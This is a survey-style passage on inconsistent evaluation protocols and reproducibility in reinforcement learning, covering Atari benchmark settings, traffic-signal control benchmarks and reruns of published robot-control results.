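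The network receives a stack of four pictures because a single picture of Pong, like a cart-pole observation without the velocities, shows where things are but not where they are going. Four pictures reveal direction and speed, but not everything that determines what happens next. The game's state is in the console's 128 bytes of memory, and some of it never appears on the screen or appeared there long ago. According to Bellemare and colleagues, predicting the player's paddle exactly in Atari's Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions, and the network receives no record of its actions.

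Reward clipping also discards information. DQN's developers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same hyperparameters would work in games with different scoring. As a result, the agent cannot distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe the effect in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

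For these reasons, Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should treat ALE as a partially observable process, in which each image is an observation and stacking and merging frames help make up for what it leaves out. Papers often blur the difference between an observation and a state. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), for example, stacks four frames to deal with partial observability, but then calls the stack the state. The difference matters because frame skip and stack size determine how much information the agent has, so studies that use different values are testing their algorithms on different problems.

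### Where the protocols diverged

By 2017, hundreds of papers had used ALE. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared how those papers trained and scored their agents, and found that researchers often set results side by side without noticing that the rules differed. One reason researchers relied on published scores was the time needed to rerun other people's algorithms. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that training one agent on one game takes about a week on one graphics processor, so rerunning an algorithm on the whole suite takes more than a year of processor time.

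| Choice | What studies did | What Machado and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | At game over, or at the first lost life | Game over only |
| Tuning of hyperparameters | On a few games, on all games, or separately for each game | On a few games, with the rest for testing |
| Training budget | A number of episodes, or a number of frames | Frames, including the skipped ones |
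| Reported score | Average after training, best policy during training, or area under the learning curve | Average of the last 100 training episodes, at several points in training |
| Randomness | None, or one of several kinds | Sticky actions |

In many games the player has several lives. An agent that trains only to game over may take a long time to learn that losing a life is bad, since its score doesn't change at that moment. DQN's developers therefore ended each training episode at the first lost life. A lost life then counts as a termination, and the agent forfeits all the reward it could still have earned. They still evaluated the agent on complete games, so it trained on one task and was tested on another. Machado and colleagues object that the number of lives is game-specific information that a general agent shouldn't need, and they cite later work in which ending episodes this way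 made results worse.

Reporting the best policy favours unstable algorithms. In the game Centipede, Machado and colleagues trained DQN alongside Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, an older learning rule that works on hand-designed features of the screen. The older method reached a high score early and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but it performed more steadily. The best of many noisy measurements is also too high on average, because some are high by luck.

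The length of training also matters. When Machado and colleagues trained DQN on 60 games, it had its highest score at 200 million frames in only 35 of them. In the other 25, a study that stopped earlier would have reported a better result for the same algorithm. They ran DQN five times on each game, whereas the original DQN results came from a single run.

### Memorised play and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In almost every game, the emulator starts from the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. An algorithm can therefore get a high score by finding a good sequence of actions and repeating it, without reading the screen.

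Some of the researchers behind ALE built an algorithm called the Brute to see how far this would go. The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the points each earned. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better sequence. Under an earlier protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then added sticky actions to the emulator's interface. At each frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action takes effect at once in 75% of cases, one frame late in about 19% and two frames late in about 5%, so the average delay is a third of a frame. A human player would hardly notice, but in a memorised sequence the delays add up because each one shifts everything after it. The chance that ten changes of action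 in a row all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and for twenty changes it is 0.3%.

The test used the five original tuning games. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
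| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute, which unlike DQN and Sarsa(λ) does not read the screen, came first in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions but last in all five games with them. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially harm only the Brute. That is fair for DQN, whose scores changed by at most 11%, rising in some games and falling in others. Sarsa(λ) lost much less than the Brute, but its scores still fell by 10% to 19% in four of the five games, and in Space Invaders it went from slightly ahead of DQN to slightly behind.

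DQN's developers had tried to stop memorisation by beginning each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. This varies the starting position but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway the idle start has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can ruin good play in a game such as Q*bert, where one wrong jump takes the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can let go of the joystick before reaching the edge, and the old action will probably not last long enough to cause a fall.

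### The reference human and the world record

Points in Pong and points in Asterix have nothing in common, so researchers rescale each game's score before they average across games:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (reference human's score − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1. The reference human is a games tester employed by DQN's developers, and Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this is a poor standard for calling an agent "superhuman". They found world records for 58 of 61 games and scaled them the same way. The median was about 44 for the records and about 2 for Rainbow. In half of the games, the record was at least about 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score.

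Toromanoff and colleagues proposed SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms), which replaces the tester's scores with world records. It adopts sticky actions, gives the agent all 18 actions in every game, withholds information about lives, and removes the usual limit on episode length. They then used it to measure how much the protocol affects scores. Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.20% on the world-record scale. When they retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, keeping the original 30-minute episodes, the median was 2.61%.

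The difference of 1.59 percentage points between the two Rainbow results is close to the 1.8 points that separate DQN from Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Several years of improvements to the algorithm therefore made about as much difference as a change of settings. Most games had only one run, but on 14 games with five runs the median varied by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment does not show how much of the gap each setting produced, because the retrained Rainbow used new code as well as new rules, and the published scores came from the best policy during training rather than an average over training.

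Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, was the first agent to beat the games tester in all 57 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calls the claim of superhuman performance misleading, for the same reason as Toromanoff and colleagues. In the tables of *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Agent57 passes the world record in three of the first ten games in alphabetical order. It trained on 100 billion frames per game, 500 times the usual amount. On the record scale, it scores 1.18 in Alien and 0.28 in Amidar.

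Players set many world records in sessions of several hours, so an agent whose episodes stop after 30 minutes cannot reach them. The record in Asterix is 1,000,000, but the emulator's score resets to 0 at that point, so the agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* counts as having missed the record even though it reaches 999,999.

### Changing one setting at a time

Castro measured the effect of individual settings by training the same algorithm, DQN, with the code library Dopamine. He changed one part of the environment at a time and ran each version five times.

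DQN's learning curves varied widely with frame skip and frame stacking. Both settings change the information the agent receives, and frame skip also changes how often it can act. With a skip of 4, the agent can act 15 times a second, and with a skip of 16, fewer than four times.

The set of available actions made a large difference too. ALE can offer the agent all 18 actions or only those that do something different in the game at hand. In Phoenix, for example, the left, up-left and down-left positions all move the ship left, and the reduced set has 8 actions. An algorithm with the full set has to learn that many of its actions are duplicates. Most libraries use the reduced set by default, but SABER requires the full one, as do Machado and colleagues. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the reduced set for some games differs between versions of the standard Atari library, and that this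 explained one person's trouble reproducing a Breakout result.

The third setting with a large effect was whether an episode ends when the player loses a life, and popular libraries have different defaults. Gymnasium and Dopamine let the episode continue, while Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end it. These are different tasks, so if a study reports using a library's standard Atari settings, readers need to know which library it was.

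Default settings can also combine in unexpected ways. In version 5 of the Atari environments, ALE repeats each action four times. Older training code also repeats actions, because it was written for versions that left this to the user. When the old code runs on the new version, each action lasts 4 × 4 = 16 frames. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) disclose in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* that their agents trained this way. They report higher scores than published PPO in 36 of 49 games after 10 million decisions, which they describe as five times fewer than the 50 million behind other published results. At 16 frames each, however, 10 million decisions come to 160 million frames, not far below the usual 200 million. The agents also chose actions less often than those baselines, so their scores and the published ones come from different tasks. The comparisons that Pham and colleagues ran themselves,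 on ten games, are better evidence for their method.

Other recent papers use still other combinations of settings. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sticky actions and trains on 47 games for 20 million frames. *Squeezing More from the Stream* uses idle starts and trains on 26 games for up to 100 million frames. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the CleanRL code with an older set of environments that lacks Surround, so it reports on 56 games instead of 57.

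Some benchmarks go further and change the games while keeping their names. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that learn from example videos, uses the environment ALE/Seaquest-v5 but changes the frame skip to 5, ends the episode when a life is lost and adds bonuses for picking up divers and surfacing, which it reads from the console's memory. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models that process both images and text on 20 games, with three frames per action, no sticky actions and 30-second runs. Neither benchmark's scores are meant to be compared with DQN's, but someone who searches for results on Seaquest will find all of them under the same name.

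### Which games count

Even with identical settings, the choice of games can change which algorithm scores higher. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the suite, using five runs per game and a trimmed average of human-normalised scores. Their ranking changed with the subset.

*Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) gives a short proof that some risk of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a subset leaves out at least one game, and algorithms A and B score the same everywhere except in that game, where A beats B. A is better on the full suite, but the subset gives them equal scores. The most a subset can guarantee is that it never ranks B above A, and any weighted sum of scores without negative weights meets this condition. The guarantee covers only cases in which one algorithm is at least as good as the other in every game. When each wins some games, as DQN and Rainbow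 do, a subset can reverse their order.

Researchers use subsets of the Atari games because the full suite is expensive to run. Earlier papers picked their own games, such as the seven in the first DQN paper. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games cost between $10,670 and $35,759 in rented computing. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the games that best predict an algorithm's median score over the whole suite. The best five were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, which they named Atari-5. A weighted combination of scores on these games came within about 10% of the true median. Predictions from DQN's seven games were off by about 39%, compared with 27% from Name This Game alone.

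Atari-5 was less accurate on a paper from outside the collection, where it underestimated the medians of the paper's four algorithms by 13% to 26% and swapped two of them in the ranking. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that the environment settings differed, because Rainbow's median was 147% of the human reference in that paper and 223% in their own data. Much of the error was the same for all four algorithms, so comparisons within the paper were more accurate than the absolute estimates. This supports their advice to compare Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

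Atari-5 also gives poor coverage of games in which rewards are rare and the agent has to explore for a long time to find any. Most algorithms in the collection scored close to random play in those games, so the scores were poor predictors of the median, and the search did not select those games. A researcher working on exploration has to test on them separately.

The games listed in a named subset can also differ between studies. The developers of Agent57 assembled a "challenging set" of ten games on which progress had been slow. Aitchison and colleagues list Gravitar among the ten. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, credit the same developers with the set but list Surround instead of Gravitar. The other nine games are the same.

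### Whether the suite is used up

Many researchers now regard ALE as saturated. Agent57 outscored the human games tester in every game, and in a short-training version of the benchmark, some agents beat the tester's scores on average after only two hours of play. Pong is no longer useful for comparing algorithms once most of them reach its top score. Castro concedes that the suite may no longer be useful if the aim is only to play Atari games well.

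Results on the hardest games are evidence against this view. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer, an agent that discovers multi-step skills such as climbing down a ladder and then chooses among them, on their ten challenging games. They used sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. Wayfarer's median human-normalised score was 0.69 after 200 million frames, so it still scored below the games tester in at least half of the games. In Pitfall!, neither Wayfarer nor any agent they compared it with scored above zero. Agents are even further behind human world records. Rainbow-IQN, the improved agent that Toromanoff and colleagues built, had a median score of 3.1% when normalised by those records.

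High scores can also hide shallow learning. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games so that researchers could edit them, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo or changing an object's colour. They trained PPO on the unmodified versions of 15 games and tested it on edited ones without further training. Scores mostly fell, which extended earlier findings that agents often fail when a game becomes simpler. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents rely on shortcuts and that the suite is far from solved. However, some of their edits turn bonuses into penalties, so a trained agent would lose points however well it had understood the original game. Edits that leave the right way to play unchanged or make it easier are stronger evidence of shortcuts.

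JAXtari also creates another version of each game. Its developers aimed for similar learning behaviour and did not try to reproduce the emulator exactly. In their comparison, with three runs per game, PPO's final scores on JAXtari and ALE were of the same order of magnitude. That is close enough for studying shortcuts, but a Breakout score from JAXtari cannot replace a Breakout score from ALE.

Castro argues for keeping the suite because it helps researchers understand algorithms. The games are varied and well known to researchers, and people with no interest in reinforcement learning designed them. These advantages remain even if there are no records left to break, but they depend on researchers using the games as tests. Researchers originally tuned on some games and tested on unseen ones, but Castro notes that they now commonly tune and test on the same set. Even a group that tunes on five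 games today starts from settings that others refined on the whole suite over more than a decade.

New versions of the games could restore part of that separation. Many cartridges have built-in modes and difficulty levels, which Machado and colleagues made available in their revision of ALE, so an agent trained on the default Freeway can be tested on a variant it has never seen. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier suggested a larger step: if general play on the Atari 2600 became achievable, researchers could move on to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and so on towards current consoles.

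## Traffic-signal control, where each study built its own task

Researchers who train agents to control traffic lights have no common starting point like the Atari games, which stay the same even when studies use different settings. *Back to Basics* (2021) points out that a junction has no obvious source of raw data comparable to a game's screen, and no clear reward comparable to a game's points. For years, each group therefore designed its own observation and reward, and often its own roads and traffic.

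*Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) cites studies in which delays at signals made up 12% to 55% of commuting time.

The agent controls the lights at a junction. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as straight-on traffic from the north and south. In a typical set-up, the agent chooses a phase every 10 seconds for a simulated hour, or 360 decisions per episode. If it changes the phase, the first 3 of the 10 seconds go to a yellow light, so frequent changes waste time, but waiting too long to change leaves a queue on the other road. Some designs let the agent pick any phase, and others only let it keep the current phase or move on to the next in a fixed order.

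### Six designs from 2018 to 2020

*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists the simulator, road networks and main metrics of 21 published methods. Six well-known ones are IntelliLight (2018), LIT, PressLight and CoLight (all 2019), and MPLight and FMA2C (both 2020). The table combines that list with descriptions from Ault and Sharon and from *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LIT. For PressLight and CoLight, the table gives the observation and reward from Mei and colleagues' reimplementations.

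| Method | Observation | Reward | Roads and traffic | Simulator | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliLight | Image of vehicle positions, queue lengths and other measures | Weighted sum of several traffic measures | One junction in Jinan, data not public | SUMO | Travel time, speed, queue, approximate delay |
| LIT | Vehicles per lane, current phase | Minus total queue length | Camera and road-sensor records from two Chinese cities, not public; Los Angeles, public | SUMO | Travel time |
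| PressLight | Vehicles per lane, current phase | Pressure | Jinan, not public; State College and Manhattan, public | CityFlow | Travel time |
| CoLight | Vehicles per lane, current phase | Number of waiting vehicles | Hangzhou, Jinan and Manhattan, all public | CityFlow | Travel time |
| MPLight | Pressure, current phase | Pressure | Artificial 4×4 grid; Manhattan | CityFlow | Travel time, throughput |
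| FMA2C | Waiting time of the first vehicle in each queue | Local reward that also counts neighbouring junctions | Artificial 4×4 grid; Monaco with 18 added signals and inflated traffic | SUMO | Queue, throughput, delay |

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source simulator widely accepted by transport researchers. CityFlow is a newer simulator optimised for reinforcement learning. Pressure measures how much fuller the roads into a junction are than the roads out of it, but studies define it differently. Ault and Sharon calculate it from queue lengths, and Mei and colleagues from vehicle density.

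Of the 21 methods, 11 used SUMO and 10 used CityFlow. All ten CityFlow papers reported average travel time, but only two of the SUMO papers did. The other nine used queue length, waiting time, throughput or some form of delay. Most SUMO results therefore could not be compared with the CityFlow results, even if one ignores the difference in simulators.

Some differences between the tasks do not appear in the papers. FMA2C's sensors detect cars up to 50 metres away. The MPLight paper doesn't state a sensor range, and Ault and Sharon had to read MPLight's code to find that there was no limit. If a stopped car takes up 7.5 metres, a sensor with a 50-metre range counts about seven cars whether the queue holds seven or twenty.

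### Counting the inputs for one junction

The size of the observation depends heavily on how a study defines it. For example, a four-way junction with three lanes on each approach has 12 incoming lanes. If its signal has eight phases, the current phase is usually encoded as a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for the active phase and 0 for the rest.

| Definition of the observation | Calculation | Numbers |
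|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per lane and phase, as in LIT | 12 + 8 | 20 |
| Seven measurements per lane and phase | 12 × 7 + 8 | 92 |
| Presence and speed of a vehicle in every 5-metre cell of 300-metre lanes, and phase | 12 × 60 × 2 + 8 | 1,448 |

Every row describes the same cars on the same roads. The seven measurements are the ones available in RESCO, the shared platform that Ault and Sharon released in 2021: stopped vehicles, approaching vehicles, total and maximum waiting time, total speed, arrivals and departures. The last row follows Genders and Razavi (2016), which *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) credits with starting the shift towards such detailed inputs.

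### What the definition is worth in seconds

LIT's developers argued that the 20 numbers were enough, and that the right reward was simply minus the total queue length. Their argument for the reward is short. Every second, each stopped vehicle adds one second of waiting to the total. Adding up the queue lengths over all seconds therefore gives the total waiting time of all vehicles. If four cars stand in a queue for 30 seconds, they wait 120 seconds between them, and if ten cars pass in that time, the average wait is 12 seconds. In general,

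average travel time = (sum of queue lengths over all seconds) / (number of vehicles) + driving time on an empty road

The last term is constant, so the policy that minimises queues also minimises travel time. This result assumes that every vehicle is either stopped or moving at full speed, and that the discount factor is 1. The argument for the observation needs a stronger assumption, that vehicles arrive and leave at steady rates. The number of vehicles in a lane at the next step is then the present number, plus arrivals, minus departures if the light is green. An agent can work out both rates from changes in the count.

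Zheng and colleagues tested the choices of observation and reward separately, on one four-way junction in SUMO with 550 vehicles per lane per hour. They first kept queue length as the reward and varied the observation, which always included the signal phase. They then kept vehicle counts as the observation and varied the reward.

| Observation (reward: queue length) | Travel time, seconds | Reward (observation: vehicle counts) | Travel time, seconds |
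|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts | 31.66 | Queue length | 31.66 |
| Queue length | 50.52 | Number of vehicles | 33.21 |
| Average waiting time | 59.92 | Waiting time | 37.32 |
| Image | 38.16 | Delay | 105.57 |
| Image and vehicle counts | 38.27 | Delay and queue length | 40.02 |

With the same algorithm, junction and traffic, the worst observation nearly doubled travel time and the worst reward more than tripled it. Adding an image to the counts increased travel time by 21%. The agent could have ignored the image, so the best possible policy cannot have got worse. The larger network probably needed more training. In a separate test, IntelliLight took about 5,760 training iterations to converge and LIT about 2,880.

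This experiment used steady traffic, the case in which the theory guarantees that counts are enough, and the table gives one figure per combination, with no spread across seeds. The results on recorded traffic are better evidence for the design. LIT had shorter travel times than IntelliLight at all 12 junctions, although it took its type of network from IntelliLight. A standard signal-timing formula that involves no learning also beat IntelliLight at five of the junctions.

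### RESCO: published gains on new roads

Ault and Sharon built RESCO to compare such methods under the same conditions. It runs on SUMO and uses roads and calibrated traffic that transport researchers had already modelled for the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each city has three tasks: a single junction, a corridor of several junctions, and a congested region. The user chooses which lane measurements the agent receives, how far its sensors see, and how to weight five reward terms.

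RESCO's developers first checked their code on artificial grids like those in the original papers, where the published rankings of MPLight and FMA2C held. MPLight's developers had reported a 13% improvement over MaxPressure, a rule without learning that gives the green light to the phase with the highest pressure. RESCO's version of MPLight beat MaxPressure by 11%. FMA2C's developers had reported a 19% improvement over IDQN, in which each junction has its own independent DQN agent. The improvement in RESCO was 44%.

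They did not hold in the two cities. The table gives the average delay per vehicle, in seconds, for the best training episode, averaged over five seeds. IPPO is the PPO counterpart of IDQN.

| Task | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
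| Cologne, one junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

IDQN beat MPLight and FMA2C on all six tasks, although both have mechanisms for coordinating neighbouring junctions. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight does worse because all its junctions share one network, which works on a grid of identical junctions but not in a city where each one is different.

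Another weakness of the table is that it reports each algorithm's best episode, a practice Machado and colleagues criticised in Atari research. MPLight's 78-second delay in the Ingolstadt region comes from episode 64, after which training diverged and the delay rose above 200 seconds. IPPO has the best figure on four tasks, but IDQN was ahead over the last ten episodes of training on every task except the Cologne region.

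The comparison may favour IDQN somewhat, because Ault and Sharon had introduced this version of it with a colleague in 2020, and the benchmark uses the same 200-metre sensor range as that earlier work. They didn't tune hyperparameters for each task. They tried giving MPLight the same measurements as IDQN, which helped at the single Ingolstadt junction but not in most other cases. Otherwise, each method kept its own observation and reward, because these are a large part of what its developers proposed. RESCO therefore compares complete designs, and its results don't show whether IDQN won because of its learning rule or its inputs.

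### LibSignal: the same methods in two simulators

LibSignal, a library by Mei and colleagues, can run the same method on the same roads in two simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, and includes a converter that translates roads and traffic between them. It also contains three non-learning controllers, seven learning methods and nine datasets, each consisting of a road network and its traffic.

Conversion alone did not make the simulators' results match. In *Libsignal*, the journal version of the paper, Mei, Lei and colleagues (2023) ran a controller with fixed timings on 16 junctions in Hangzhou. Average travel time was 689 seconds in CityFlow and 301 in SUMO. After they adjusted the settings, it was 628 seconds in CityFlow and 573 in SUMO. Some differences remained because vehicles in SUMO change lanes according to traffic and sometimes slow down at random, while those in CityFlow generally don't.

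The next table gives average travel times in seconds after calibration.

| Method | Cologne junction, CityFlow | Cologne junction, SUMO | 4×4 grid, CityFlow | 4×4 grid, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 63.4 | 55.2 | 160.9 | 154.1 |
| IDQN | 58.1 | 61.7 | 143.1 | 149.1 |
| IPPO | 51.0 | 58.4 | 545.4 | 237.5 |
| PressLight | 58.3 | 62.0 | 149.7 | 152.8 |
| MPLight | 60.3 | 85.3 | 139.2 | 147.2 |

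On each network, the four learning methods rank in the same order in both simulators, but their ranking relative to MaxPressure can change. At the Cologne junction, MaxPressure is the worst of the five methods in CityFlow and the best in SUMO, so whether learning appears to help there depends on the simulator. Mei and colleagues write that IDQN and similar methods always beat the controllers without learning, which is inconsistent with their own results for this junction.

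MPLight beats MaxPressure on the grid by 13% in CityFlow, the simulator MPLight's developers used, and by under 5% in SUMO. On the Cologne corridor, it does worse than MaxPressure in both simulators. This agrees with RESCO's finding that MPLight does well on regular grids and poorly on irregular city roads.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Mei and colleagues report an approximate delay, defined as 1 minus the ratio of average speed to the speed limit. At the Cologne junction in SUMO, it is 3.15 for MaxPressure and 0.44 for IDQN, although vehicles got through faster under MaxPressure. The delay cannot exceed 1 under that definition, so the two figures cannot be on the same scale. Mei and colleagues recommend that every paper report travel time.

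Tasks in a shared library can also change while keeping their names, as Ant did when MuJoCo stopped calculating contact forces. On the Cologne corridor in CityFlow, a controller that changes phase every 10 seconds had an average travel time of 93 seconds in the 2022 version of the paper and 502 in the 2023 version. This controller learns nothing, so random seeds cannot explain the difference. The later paper describes an extra calibration step that changes how the software converts phases from SUMO, which may be the cause. MPLight also fell from best learning method on that corridor in 2022 to second worst in 2023, while IDQN rose from worst to second best.

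The name IDQN refers to different designs in RESCO and LibSignal. In RESCO it is Ault and Sharon's design, which observes queues, approaching vehicles, speeds and waiting times, and uses waiting time as its reward. In LibSignal it is LIT's design, which observes vehicle counts and uses queue length as its reward. A paper that reports beating IDQN therefore also has to name the library.

### Whether researchers now use the shared platforms

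Several recent studies build on these platforms. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) uses RESCO to connect its agents to a simulation of traffic incidents. *OracleTSC* (2026) controls traffic lights with a language model and tests it on CityFlow1x1, one of the networks in LibSignal.

Two studies can use the same network with different traffic, however. LibSignal has four traffic files for CityFlow1x1, and IDQN's travel time in CityFlow ranges from 67 to 108 seconds across them. Results can also vary widely between runs of the same method. *OracleTSC* reports travel times between 140.2 and 243.5 seconds across seeds and calls this a narrow band, but the longest is 74% higher than the shortest. It adds that studies of language models for traffic control rarely use many seeds because training is expensive.

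Other groups still build their own tasks. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) takes its traffic from hourly counts in Kuwait to avoid the idealised networks on which most controllers are tested. *LightSim* (2026) introduces another simulator, with 16 city scenarios and seven baseline controllers, partly because different SUMO versions and file formats make published results hard to reproduce exactly. These reasons are sensible, but both studies add tasks on which no earlier method has a score.

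The choice of baseline also remains a weakness. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), many studies train and test agents on the same narrow range of traffic, and researchers often compare them with fixed signal timings. Most real signals that matter for this comparison are actuated, meaning they respond to vehicle detectors, and are harder to beat.

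### A fixed observation and a real junction

A good argument against making every study use the same observation is that an agent has to work with the sensors already installed at its junction. An algorithm that performs best with perfect vehicle counts over 200 metres may be useless where detectors cover only the last 20 metres.

LIT, for example, uses 20 numbers that are easy for a neural network to process but hard for a road authority to collect. They include a count of every vehicle on each 300-metre approach, updated at every decision. In one of the Chinese cities in the LIT study, sensors in the road produced a reading only every two to three minutes. The researchers could feed these records into SUMO and get exact live counts from the simulation, but the sensors could not have provided those counts.

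In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the observation changes after training. They trained agents in one simulation and tested them in another, using LibSignal and ten road networks, some adapted from RESCO. They calibrated the two simulations to agree, then altered the second in a known way. To change the observation, they added random noise, switched off between 5% and 70% of the lane detectors, or shortened the detection zone to between 10 and 100 metres.

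Travel time rose under all three changes. The short detection zones typically raised it the most and the failed detectors the least. The best remedy was typically a model that reconstructs the true reading from the faulty one, but no method helped on every network. With failed detectors, the agent often performed worse with even the best remedy than with none. The detailed results for each network come from single runs, so small differences between remedies in those results mean little.

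Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that scores are weak evidence of performance in deployment when nothing changes between training and testing. Their experiment also shows how a benchmark can avoid the conflict. It can train every algorithm on the same stated observation and then test each one with the same stated set of sensor faults, so the results stay comparable even though the sensors vary. This doesn't replace a test at the junction, since a real detector may fail in ways the list doesn't include.

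*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It contains 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, all with Gymnasium's interface. In the basic tasks, an observation has 9 to 25 numbers and an action has 2 to 36, because buildings such as houses and offices have different rooms and equipment. The benchmark tests how well algorithms handle these differences. A shared format describes each building's rooms and equipment, so a single policy can control buildings of different types. A fixed split between training and test buildings keeps the comparison fair.

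Scores are relative to a conventional controller, which scores 1. Because returns are negative, a lower score is better. Even on this common scale, results for one building type don't necessarily apply to another, nor do results for one season necessarily apply to the whole year. Taboga and colleagues trained a separate PPO agent for each of eight houses to hold a constant temperature. PPO beat the conventional controller in all eight houses in one season and in none in the other.

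## Rerunning published robot-control results in 2017 and 2018

In the cases so far, studies disagreed mostly because they ran different tasks under the same name. Researchers can also fail to reproduce a published score even in the right environment. The first systematic attempts to reproduce deep reinforcement learning results date from 2017 and 2018. Most came from a group at McGill University in Montreal, which reran well-known algorithms on Gym's simulated robots.

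### TRPO and DDPG on two robots

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), Islam, Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO and DDPG, two algorithms that other papers often used as baselines. They ran them on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. HalfCheetah episodes do not end when the robot falls.

The group used existing code for TRPO from rllab, an open-source library, and for DDPG from a later method called Q-Prop, because several papers had used this code for their baselines. It then changed one hyperparameter at a time, left the rest at their defaults, and averaged five runs for each choice.

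Several of these choices changed the results on HalfCheetah. A policy network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat the two smaller shapes for both algorithms, but the papers on Q-Prop and a related method had not used that shape for their baselines. Earlier papers had reported that DDPG worked best with a reward scale of 0.1, meaning that every reward is multiplied by 0.1 before the algorithm learns from it, but the rerun got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no rescaling. On Hopper most settings made less difference, and DDPG was unstable with every setting the group tried.

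The next table compares published scores with those from the rerun. Each score is the highest average return reached during training, the measure most of the earlier papers reported.

| Algorithm and robot | Published in earlier work | Rerun, after about 125,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 2,889; 4,734; 4,855 | 5,197 |
| TRPO, Hopper | 2,486; 3,669 | 3,476 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 6,614; 7,490 | 4,461 |
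| DDPG, Hopper | 2,604; 3,296 | 1,642 |

The group could not match DDPG's published scores on either robot, although it trained for at least four times as many episodes as the papers that reported them. Using other papers' hyperparameters on Hopper did not help. TRPO came closer, but on HalfCheetah it needed two to five times as much training to pass the score of 4,855 that the original code had reached in about 12,500 episodes.

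Some published baselines were too low. The 2016 paper that introduced rllab reported an average return of 1,914 for TRPO on HalfCheetah after 500 training iterations. With tuned settings, rllab's TRPO averaged 3,576 after the same number of iterations. A new method that beat the 2016 figure might still have scored lower than a well-tuned TRPO.

The high DDPG scores may have come from unreported settings or lucky runs, so none of this proves that they were wrong. Islam and colleagues note that several well-known codebases, including rllab, contained a tool for finding the best random seed.

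### Four algorithms, four robots

Many of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which added PPO and ACKTR. ACKTR limits the size of policy updates as TRPO does, but with a different approximation. The study also added two robots, Walker2d and Swimmer, which is a jointed chain that moves through a fluid. Each algorithm ran five times on each robot, always with the same five seeds, and the main comparisons used two million training steps.

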